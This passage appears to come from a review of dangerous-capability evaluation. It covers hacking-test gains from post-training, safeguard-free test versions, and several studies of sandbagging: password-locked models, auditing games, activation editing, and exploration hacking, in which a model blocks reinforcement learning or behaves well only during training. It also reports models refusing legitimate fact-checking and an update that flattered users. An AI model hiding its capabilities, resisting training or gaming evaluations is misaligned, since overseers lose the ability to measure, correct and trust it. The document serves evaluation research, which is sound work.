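Three months later, Moonshot's own work partly answered this question. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, most of it reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's in-house hacking test. The new model scored 81.0% with the cuts to security material and 90.5% without them.

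The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Maier explains that the model gets the source code, a compiled copy and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. Moonshot noticed that the model kept improving at this during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

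The removal cancelled only

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%

of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the rest probably came from becoming a better programmer and a more persistent agent, which fits Irregular's explanation better than The Decoder's. It also means that a developer can't keep hacking skill out of a coding model just by removing text about hacking.

The same figures show that a model's score at release may be a poor guide to R. In July, government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed far behind the leading models. By October, its developer, Moonshot, had nearly tripled its score on a demanding test by training it further. Moonshot doesn't give the cost, which may be well beyond the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary attacker could have done. But it is reason to be cautious about the hacking results for gpt-oss. Wallace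 and colleagues saw little gain from 264 puzzles and concluded that general training had already given the model most of the ability it needed, whereas Kimi K3 improved greatly with much more general training.

Moonshot defended the release by arguing that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, for instance when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. By this measure, the cuts took K3.1 Pro from 4.8 points above V4.1-Flash to 4.7 points below it, so it added no measured capability on the test beyond what was already public. But attackers can now download a model that exploits four out of five of the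 flaws in the test.

It is unclear whether the marginal claim would hold after fine-tuning. Moonshot compared two ways of training the model, and Maier's account of the announcement mentions no attempt to train the missing skill back into the released version. An attacker would need to recover less than five points to match V4.1-Flash as tested, but could also fine-tune V4.1-Flash. A fair comparison would fine-tune both models with the same security material and budget.

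### Closed models without their safeguards

Users of a closed model can't change its weights, but they may find a prompt that gets around its refusals. Testers can ask the developer for a version without safeguards instead of searching for every such prompt. UK AISI and CAISI did something similar in the Kimi K3 comparison, where they ran the American closed models with external filters off to measure the models' full capability.

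OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model to test for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One had the external biology filters switched off but could still refuse requests. Another, called "railfree", had neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards, and OpenAI never released it. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

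On SecureBio's virology test, the version with its filters off scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. All four versions in the published comparison scored between about 59% and 62%. These scores exclude questions a model refused, so, as with the Llama models, they measure knowledge separately from willingness to answer. On *ReproBAIT*, where agents rebuild biological AI tools, the railfree version achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' results. A tester with only the public version might have recorded refusals on some of the most important tasks.

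Testing each layer separately also revealed a fault that testing only the complete product would have missed. Without external filters, the first version refused only 2.1% of test requests for help getting around DNA order screening. Earlier OpenAI models, also tested without filters, had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a revised version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, but if someone had got past the external filters, the original model would have refused almost none of them.

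A railfree version is a good stand-in for what a successful jailbreaker could get from a closed model, and testers can use it without further training. But it doesn't show what the model could do after someone trained it on new material, which could happen if the weights leak or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Tse and colleagues note that customers can use such services to override safeguards on hosted models. To cover these cases, testers would have to train the railfree version on the missing subject, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

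## Could a model hide what it knows, or refuse to learn?

Testers usually take a low score after serious effort as a sign that a model can't do much better. That inference fails if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which the instructions tell the model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to its modification, that it could then no longer help people, and that it should therefore covertly do badly. The paper points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because testers have to compare the model's score with its true capability, which they may not know.

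Developers can also cause a model to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mentions that they might do so deliberately, by training the model to evade an evaluation, or accidentally, for instance through shallow unlearning.

Suppose three models take the invented land-tax exam.

| Model | First score | Best possible score without the papers | Score after training on the papers |
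|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 31% | 72% |
| B | 31% | 65% | 72% |
| C | 31% | 65% | 31% |

A and B both gain 41 points. All of A's gain is acquisition, but 34 of B's points are elicitation and only seven come from the papers. A tester who assumed B was like A would conclude that B learns quickly from documents and that withholding the papers would be a good safeguard. The tester might also conclude that training has no effect on C and that 31% is close to its limit. This second mistake is worse for anyone setting an upper bound, because C could score 65% without any new text.

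### Models locked with a password

To study hidden capability, researchers need models whose true scores they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made some by fine-tuning a strong model on two kinds of example:

question → a weak model's answer
password + question + password → a strong model's answer.

The finished model performs well only when the password is present. Its score with the password shows how much capability there is to recover. The researchers then try to recover that capability without the password. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion.

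On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of that gain must be elicitation. The same reasoning applies to Deeb and Roger's test on different facts. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one area of mathematics recovered hidden performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

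When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, they ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden level. Fine-tuning may therefore not bring out a model's full hidden ability if that ability exceeds anything the testers can demonstrate.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it seldom produced a correct solution to reward.

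*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods and added a harder target, a password-locked model with circuit-breaking on top. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, failed. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

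### The auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were hiding something, but an evaluator usually doesn't know whether a model is. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore set up a contest. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed on at least one test unless a trigger was present. A blue team of similar size had to identify those models. It could compare each one of the five with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest.

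In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of combined working time and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. In the second, it had 80 hours and could train them. The percentages are the team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
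| Cedar | Sandbagger: a 70-billion-weight model that imitates Llama 3.1 8B on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger: underperforms only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest: Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

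Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the same kinds of mistake as a real weak model. The red team had trained it to match Llama 3.1 8B's full output probabilities, not just its answers. Harmless oddities also looked suspicious. An automated reader took Baobab's 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign that it was aiming for a middling score. The blue team was suspicious of Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, but Yew was a copy of the model the team was using as its honest reference.

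Changing the prompt was no more reliable. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes in response to irrelevant text, and asking models to incriminate themselves revealed nothing useful. Probes did better. They are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations, in this case one associated with dishonesty. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

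The most successful method was to fine-tune each model on one transcript of Claude solving a problem from the test. This raised Cedar's score above what it gets with its password and led the blue team to identify it. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking puzzles. A later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points, while the trigger raises it by only 13. Training on even one example can therefore raise a score by more than the model was hiding.

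The honest models sometimes improved too, by ten points for Baobab on the science test and ten for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning problems. A demonstration can show any model a better way to approach a task, and few models perform at their best when first tested. On noughts and crosses against a program that always plays the same way, copying the demonstrated moves was enough to win. Improvement after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. Suppose that one model in 20 sandbags, that all sandbaggers improve by at least ten points, and that 20% of honest models do too. Then only

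0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

of the models that improve are sandbaggers. These numbers are invented, since ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate real error rates.

These false alarms do little harm to an estimate of reachable capability, because a recovered score counts either way, whether the model was hiding the ability or was tested badly. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself to remove possible sandbagging, instead of relying on detection.

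Training on something else is riskier. An example from the science test raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but examples from other tests didn't raise Oak's score on those puzzles. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either sandbagger.

### Changing activations instead of weights

A method that leaves the weights alone and supplies no answers largely avoids the question of whether it taught an ability or uncovered one. In August 2026, Le and colleagues published one, called reference-grafting. They run a locked model on the same questions with and without its password, and average its activations in each condition. The difference between the averages gives a direction v, a list of numbers scaled to length one. While the model runs without the password, they then replace its activations h at a few layers with

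h + (t − h·v)v,

where h·v measures how far the activations lie along v, and t is the average value of h·v when the model answers honestly. This sets one number to its honest value and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the edit closed on average between 94% and 101% of the gap between the locked and honest scores, about the same as fine-tuning did. Edits along a random direction closed almost none of it. In one model examined closely, the score stayed low until the edited number was about 60% of the way to its honest value, then jumped. This may explain why earlier attempts at steering failed, since steering that falls short of that point leaves the score low.

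Le and colleagues used school science questions to find a direction that also improved a sandbagging model's answers to WMDP biology questions. Editing the model with that direction can't have taught it biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. But the direction depended on how the model was made to underperform. One taken from a model told to do badly was useless on a model fine-tuned to do badly.

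These recoveries also relied on information an auditor may not have, because the honest activations came from running the models with their passwords. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28%. It also failed on the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, with a recovery of −11%. On the circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, it seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at the chosen letter, but 35% when they required coherent text.

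*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), a companion study by the same three researchers, suggests why the right layer matters. In their account, early layers record a signal to sandbag, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. An edit works if it comes after the last layer that records the signal and before the layer that uses it. Changing one layer recovered at least 70% of the hidden performance in 28 of 33 cases, but in none of the circuit-broken models, where many layers both record and use the signal. Those models recovered fully when the researchers inserted the stored traces of a password into their attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. Traces of a wrong password in the same style worked equally well.

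*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) targets attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text. The researchers recorded which heads tend to vary together, found those that lose the most such links when a model sandbags, and trained small adjustments to them on correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.5% on WMDP when instructed to do badly. The adjustments raised its score to 62.9%, compared with 57.9% for LoRA.

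They also tested the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
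| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than putting five examples in the prompt, which conflicts with the earlier studies. This may be because the fine-tuning examples came from a general-knowledge test, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that examples from subjects outside the lock work poorly. Someone who had only fine-tuned the password-locked instruct model would have estimated its capability at about 20%, while five examples in the prompt would have raised its score above 50%.

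All the activation methods require access to the model's internals, so outside testers of a closed model depend on its developer.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that a model makes, so a model could block the training by never making the attempts that would succeed. Researchers call this exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can work, following a 2025 workshop paper on biology questions by several of the same researchers.

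They used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. The software gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the spread of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight independent attempts, each correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 90% if p is 25%, but only 0.8% if p is 0.1%.

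A flat curve alone can't distinguish a model that is resisting from an honest one that lacks the ability. The adapter that never guessed the planted eight-digit identifiers, for example, had a flat curve but wasn't resisting.

Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the ability. On a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, a model that was only told to do badly recovered within 100 training steps, while one trained to do badly stayed low for more than 500. On WMDP's biology questions, a model that aimed for any wrong answer rose from 25% to over 50%, but one that picked the shortest answer didn't improve. Always applying the same rule makes the model's attempts at a question more alike, so their rewards differ less and the algorithm has less to learn from.

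Their most realistic experiment imitated OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, with a mock search tool. When a tag marked the prompt as an evaluation, the locked model searched for vague phrases such as "biology studies" instead of the virus in the question. During reinforcement learning, it improved on prompts without the tag and got worse on prompts with it, even though the training rewarded correct answers on both.

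This weakens the evidence from any study that relies mainly on reinforcement learning, including OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues attributed gpt-oss's poor hacking results to ordinary problems, and that is still the most likely explanation. But Jang and colleagues designed their model's vague searches to look like ordinary incompetence too.

Fine-tuning on correct examples avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to find the right answer itself. Ten steps of it raised the locked biology model from 80% to 98% on prompts with the tag. On a programming test, about 100 steps on good solutions from a smaller model were enough to overcome even the strongest lock. A flat reinforcement-learning curve is much better evidence of a real limit if fine-tuning on correct answers has also failed. Jang and colleagues also found that training is harder to resist on tests with partial credit, because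 different attempts pass different parts and so earn different rewards.

For some tasks, testers have no reliable answers to train on. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) studied this case using only weaker models as supervisors. Reinforcement learning alone usually taught the sandbagging model to produce wrong answers that the supervisor rated highly. Reinforcement learning worked much better after fine-tuning on the supervisor's imperfect answers, which disrupted the sandbagging. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that the combination recovered 88–99% of full performance in gpt-oss-120b, even with Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor.

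The result depended on the model being unable to tell training from normal use. When the model could tell them apart, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science, because the model answered well during training and went back to sandbagging afterwards. A tester with an answer key could reduce this problem by also grading the answers given during training, since correct answers there are also evidence of ability.

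### How realistic are the test models?

Nearly all of these results come from models that researchers trained or told to underperform. Jang and colleagues also tested leading released models, telling them that showing high capability would lead to shutdown or retraining and varying how much else the prompt explained. When the prompt included the reasoning and a strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to about 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt included only the fact that the model was in training, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid sharing harmful information.

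In another version, 12 models had to discover their situation from files. A judge model classified 23.3% of the responses as exploration hacking when the files explained everything, and 17.9% when they explained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. The 17.9% is some evidence against that conclusion, although the researchers had written the files for the models to find, and many models reasoned about the training without acting on it.

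Wrong answers given for safety reasons may matter more in practice than planned resistance to training. A model can give them without any such plan, and unlike refusals, they look like ignorance in a multiple-choice score. A tester who removes refusals and still sees a low biology score should check whether the model is choosing wrong answers on purpose.

The test models are probably harder to catch than a real sandbagger would be. Cedar was trained in exactly how to behave, so it didn't have to reason about when to underperform or how badly. A released model would probably have to work this out as it went, and its written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't reliably sandbag undetected unless someone trained them to, though they offer no strong assurance of this.

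The locks may also be unrealistically easy to open. Most come from brief fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, although the amount was still small. A model with a lasting reason to underperform might also adapt to attempts to stop it. Some recoveries depend on how the researchers induced the sandbagging. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports that its training restored performance by making models worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to sandbag. That wouldn't help with a model that sandbags without being told to.

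Unlearned models are the closest real counterpart to password-locked models. Dang and colleagues undid most of one model's unlearning with five texts, much as a single example unlocked Cedar. The success of fine-tuning on locked models is therefore probably a fair guide to how well it would work on suppression that developers cause. It is a less reliable guide for suppression that a model develops on its own, because researchers have few natural examples to compare.

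Testers can still use password locks to check their own methods. Before relying on a flat training curve, they could password-lock a copy of the same model on the same test and see whether their training recovers the known score. If it doesn't, the original model's flat curve is weak evidence of its limits. If it does, they have ruled out hiding of roughly that kind and strength, though a circuit-broken copy would be a harder check.

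## What does an evaluation cover if the model can still learn?

Even after ruling out sandbagging, a tester has a score for only one set of conditions. The model may have been tested without documents, extra training or web access, while an attacker next year may have all three. An evaluation's coverage is the set of conditions for which its result holds. The conditions that matter most here are the materials the model receives, the training budget, the tools, the human effort and the date. Each combination is a cell in a grid, and a closed-book test of the released model fills one cell.

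### One cell in the grid

Suppose the developer wants to show that the model stays below 60% on the invented land-tax exam. The model scored 31% on the plain closed-book test. The table lists some neighbouring cells and the assumption the developer would need to extend the claim to each.

| Change from the closed-book test | The claim carries over if | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | the model wasn't refusing or choosing wrong answers | 31% |
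| Practice in the exam format, majority vote | the testers had already found about the best way to ask | 43% |
| A better prompt that a colleague finds later | the testers had already found about the best way to ask | 55% |
| Relevant paper in the context window | the papers contain little that the model can use | 66% |
| Adapter trained on the papers, relevant paper also in the window | reading and training together add little | 72% |
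| The same training and reading a year later | papers, methods and prices haven't changed much | unknown |

The claim holds as long as the model has no papers, and fails as soon as it can read one.

Because R never falls as the corpus and the budget grow, an upper bound for one cell also applies to every cell with less text and a smaller budget, while a lower bound applies to every cell with more of both. For example, if the model scores 66% with one paper open, it can reach at least 66% with forty papers and a day of training. The closed-book test has the least text and the smallest budget, so even a perfect upper bound there would cover no other cell. A developer gets the widest coverage by testing the cell with the most text and the largest budget it can manage, then arguing that the score there is close to the maximum.

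Nobody can test every cell in the grid. Three choices of materials, four of training, three of tools and three levels of effort make 108 cells, and testing them all every quarter for two years would take 864 evaluations. Each cell also contains many procedures. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in learning rate, number of steps and algorithm, and that the choice of training text makes a large difference. Attackers can also prune a model, compress it or merge it with another. Researchers haven't agreed whether to measure the size of an attack in tokens, steps, compute or human effort.

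A test result from one fine-tuning setup or stage of training can be a poor guide to another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets with four adapter settings. They tested each model after each of five passes through the data, for 400 versions in total. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later, so testing after one pass would have led to a different conclusion than testing after five.

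Grading was also a problem because some models that had practised multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the grading software marked many of those letters as unsafe. The study measured how often models gave harmful answers, not what they knew, so it is only indirect evidence about reachable capability. But anyone who tests two training budgets and assumes that the ones in between behave similarly is taking the same risk.

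### From tested cells to untested ones

Testers who can't afford a large training run can do several small ones and extrapolate the learning curve. Suppose the land-tax model scores 44% after training on 1 million tokens of rewritten papers, 48% after 2 million, 52% after 4 million and 56% after 8 million. That is four points per doubling, so three more doublings, to 64 million tokens, should give 68%. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the forecast is

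2 × √(1/4 + 4.5²/5) ≈ 4.1 points.

Here 4 is the number of scores, 4.5 is the distance in doublings from the middle of the data to the forecast, and 5 measures how widely the data are spread. The forecast is then 68%, give or take about 8 points.

That range allows for noise in the scores but assumes the line stays straight. The line also describes only one procedure, and another may do much better, as happened with the recipes for rewriting articles and books. With reinforcement learning, a flat curve may not reflect what the model can do, because the model may be resisting the training.

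A safety margin avoids forecasting the curve. The developer chooses a dangerous score T and a margin m, and acts once the measured score s reaches T − m. This works if

m ≥ R(M, D, B) − s,

but the right-hand side is exactly what the developer doesn't know. With a threshold of 60% and a margin of 20 points, the land-tax developer would act at 40% and so do nothing at 31%, yet reading and training can add 41 points. Past gains are a rough guide to the size of margin needed, but they vary enormously. A margin wide enough for the jump from 5% to 71% that better tools gave GPT-4 Turbo would block almost every release.

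Developers also set margins in time or in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Shah and colleagues explain that these margins are meant to give the developer time to prepare safeguards before a model accidentally crosses a threshold. That makes sense for a closed model, but for an open-weight model the warning has to come before release, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

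OpenAI applied a looser margin to Astra, a model it was still developing in the summer of 2026. After preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its rules, and introduced isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold, so it had been right to act on the doubt. But Astra's early scores were high enough to cause doubt, and the same rule gives little protection when a model scores low because nobody has shown it the relevant papers.

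Testers can also try to use more resources than the people they are worried about, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Unlike extrapolation and margins, this produces real evidence of what a well-resourced attempt can achieve. But one team of testers may face a great many attackers, who could together find something the testers miss even if no single attacker is better than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each team working independently on a model has a 0.5% chance of finding a procedure that crosses the threshold. Ten teams of testers would find one with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. A thousand outside teams would find one with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

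Finally, testers can compare the model with one that already has the knowledge. If an unfiltered twin is harmless, a filtered model that has caught up with it is probably harmless too. However, specialist training could take either model past the twin's original score. If both got the same papers, training and tools, it would be reasonable to expect that

R(filtered model, D, B) ≤ R(unfiltered model, D, B),

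but the developer would still need an upper bound for the unfiltered model. If the twin's training ended before the key papers appeared, its first score says nothing about their effect. And for the most capable model in the world, nobody outside its developer is likely to have a more knowledgeable one to compare it with.

### Why a bound expires

A bound that holds when a model is tested can fail later, even if the model doesn't change, because the amount of public text keeps growing. It can also fail because computing gets cheaper, which lets an attacker do more with the same budget.

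For a fixed corpus and a fixed amount of computing, better training methods bring attackers closer to R without raising it, because R already counts procedures that nobody has invented. An upper bound proved for all procedures would still hold after someone invents a new training method. A bound based on the best methods known today might not, and nearly every bound of practical use is based on known methods.

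Suppose that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result each year. After three years, a dollar achieves

1.4³ × 2³ ≈ 22 times as much.

An attacker could then repeat a $10,000 test for about $460. If the testers had assumed that attackers would spend at most $500, their twentyfold margin would be gone. The rates are invented, but any steady improvement eventually uses up a fixed margin.

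Improvement can also be sudden and large. Shah and colleagues cite a team that raised scores on a hacking benchmark as much as 20-fold by letting models use tools and reason in steps, among other changes. They warn that if a developer releases a model widely without much effort to elicit its capabilities, a later technique may reveal that the safeguards were too weak.

New text can have equally sudden effects. One paper that contains a missing step, or one well-organised dataset, may make a large difference. The number of new publications is a poor measure of how outdated an evaluation result is, because a thousand papers that repeat known findings may add nothing. A better check is to give the old model a sample of recent papers and repeat the open-book test, which takes little compute because it needs no training.

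### When to test again

Early company rules tied retesting to the amount of progress. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company used in 2025 and has since revised, had a similar rule, triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The time limits were useful because they applied even when a model's pretraining hadn't changed.

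Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on judgement. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version if that version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether this is needed, it checks versions of the model after rounds of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. These rules deal well with changes Google makes to a model. For changes in the outside world, such as a new paper that would help an unchanged model, Google relies on outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It may also test more often if progress is too fast for its safety buffer.

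OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also calls for reassessment after a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights. Both steps open up more generous cells of the grid without changing the weights. A footnote sets a looser rule for models that OpenAI has judged to be below its "High" threshold. If OpenAI fine-tunes or distils one of them, the result ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. Fine-tuning on a hazardous subject that the original model lacked knowledge of should usually count as such a reason.

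The developer can find other triggers for a retest in the assumptions behind the original result. If it assumed that no good training corpus existed, it should retest when one is published. If it assumed that training would cost too much, it should retest when the cost falls sharply or when a new method learns more from the same text. OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). When it accepts a risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

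A retest helps most when the developer can act on the result. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, because deleting the official copy would leave the downloaded copies in use. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

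The results of evaluating a closed model only have to stay valid until its next evaluation, while those for an open-weight model have to stay valid for as long as anyone might use the weights. Retesting old open weights can't undo their release, but it is still worthwhile because it can warn governments and the people who defend likely targets.

Developers can put off releasing a model's full weights, which they can't undo. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages, so that a developer can watch for problems and change its plans. One option is a split deployment, in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its own server. This gives limited protection, because attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion of a small model, and researchers don't know how much harder this is for larger ones. Developers need to test the generous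 cells before the last stage, while they can still decide against full release.

### What the frameworks require

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers that had written and published their own safety policies. Developers can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

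The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what misusers could realistically manage. It lists fine-tuning as one possible method and calls for developers to guard against sandbagging. Developers must define points during development that trigger lighter or fuller evaluations, and set safety margins that allow for capabilities the tests missed and for later improvements.

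| Framework | Condition of the model in tests | Fine-tuning | Allowance for what the tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | state-of-the-art elicitation, matching realistic misusers | listed as one method | safety margins |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | almost no refusals, best available tools | if the weights will be released | one-time result treated as a lower bound |
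| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | suitable tools and computing at test time | not named, though "other augmentations" could include it | alert thresholds before the critical level |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 | no safety training that could hide capabilities | at least basic fine-tuning, for instance to reduce refusals | informal forecast of improvement before the next test |

OpenAI comes closest to the argument of this literature when it describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the point and adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. The Preparedness Framework lists two possible responses to sandbagging. Testers can find a method that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score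 if it tried. OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate such a bound, and the experiments with locked models suggest that doing so would be difficult.

OpenAI's rules may soon change. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework to meet Californian and European requirements, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because Astra had come close to the critical hacking threshold.

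All four sets of rules treat fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities, and their instructions on elicitation don't specify which text testers should train it on. A company could comply with the wording by removing the model's refusals and giving it practice in the test format, without showing it the papers it lacks. This would fill some of the elicitation cells but leave the acquisition cells empty.

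The rules also give few numbers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reviewers graded how well companies justify their elicitation effort by comparing it with the effort a misuser might make. One framework scored 75%, partly because it names fine-tuning and other methods and ties the testers' resources to those of the people in its threat scenarios. The reviewers still wanted to know what resources it assumes those people have and how much compute the fine-tuning uses. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell which cells a result covers.

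Google acknowledges in its framework that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. But Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that "it remains an open question how much elicitation effort is appropriate".

### How much should developers test?

Some researchers doubt that developers should try to test everything a model could reach. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of attacks "computationally prohibitive". Shah and colleagues think a policy of putting in more effort than any likely attacker is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go into other safety work.

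A high score after extensive training may also exaggerate the danger. Shah and colleagues note that thresholds such as "meaningfully" helping an amateur build a biological weapon are hard to define, and that testers can't ethically carry out the whole task. Turner's review of the field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), focuses on the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Training a model more before it takes such a test doesn't narrow that gap, and may widen it if the model gets better at the questions without becoming more useful in a laboratory.

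Overestimating the danger can waste computing power and obstruct legitimate research. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, tried to have AI agents check the facts in the review, but nearly every model refused, so Turner checked them by hand. If developers treated every capability a model might reach as one it already had, models would probably refuse more legitimate researchers.

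The opposing argument is that testing only the released model makes it look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues warn that such testing may miss harmful capabilities, and may give developers an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve the test result but disappear under fine-tuning. They knew of published worst-case fine-tuning results for only one leading open-weight model. Research on defences against fine-tuning supports their second concern. Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack them, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

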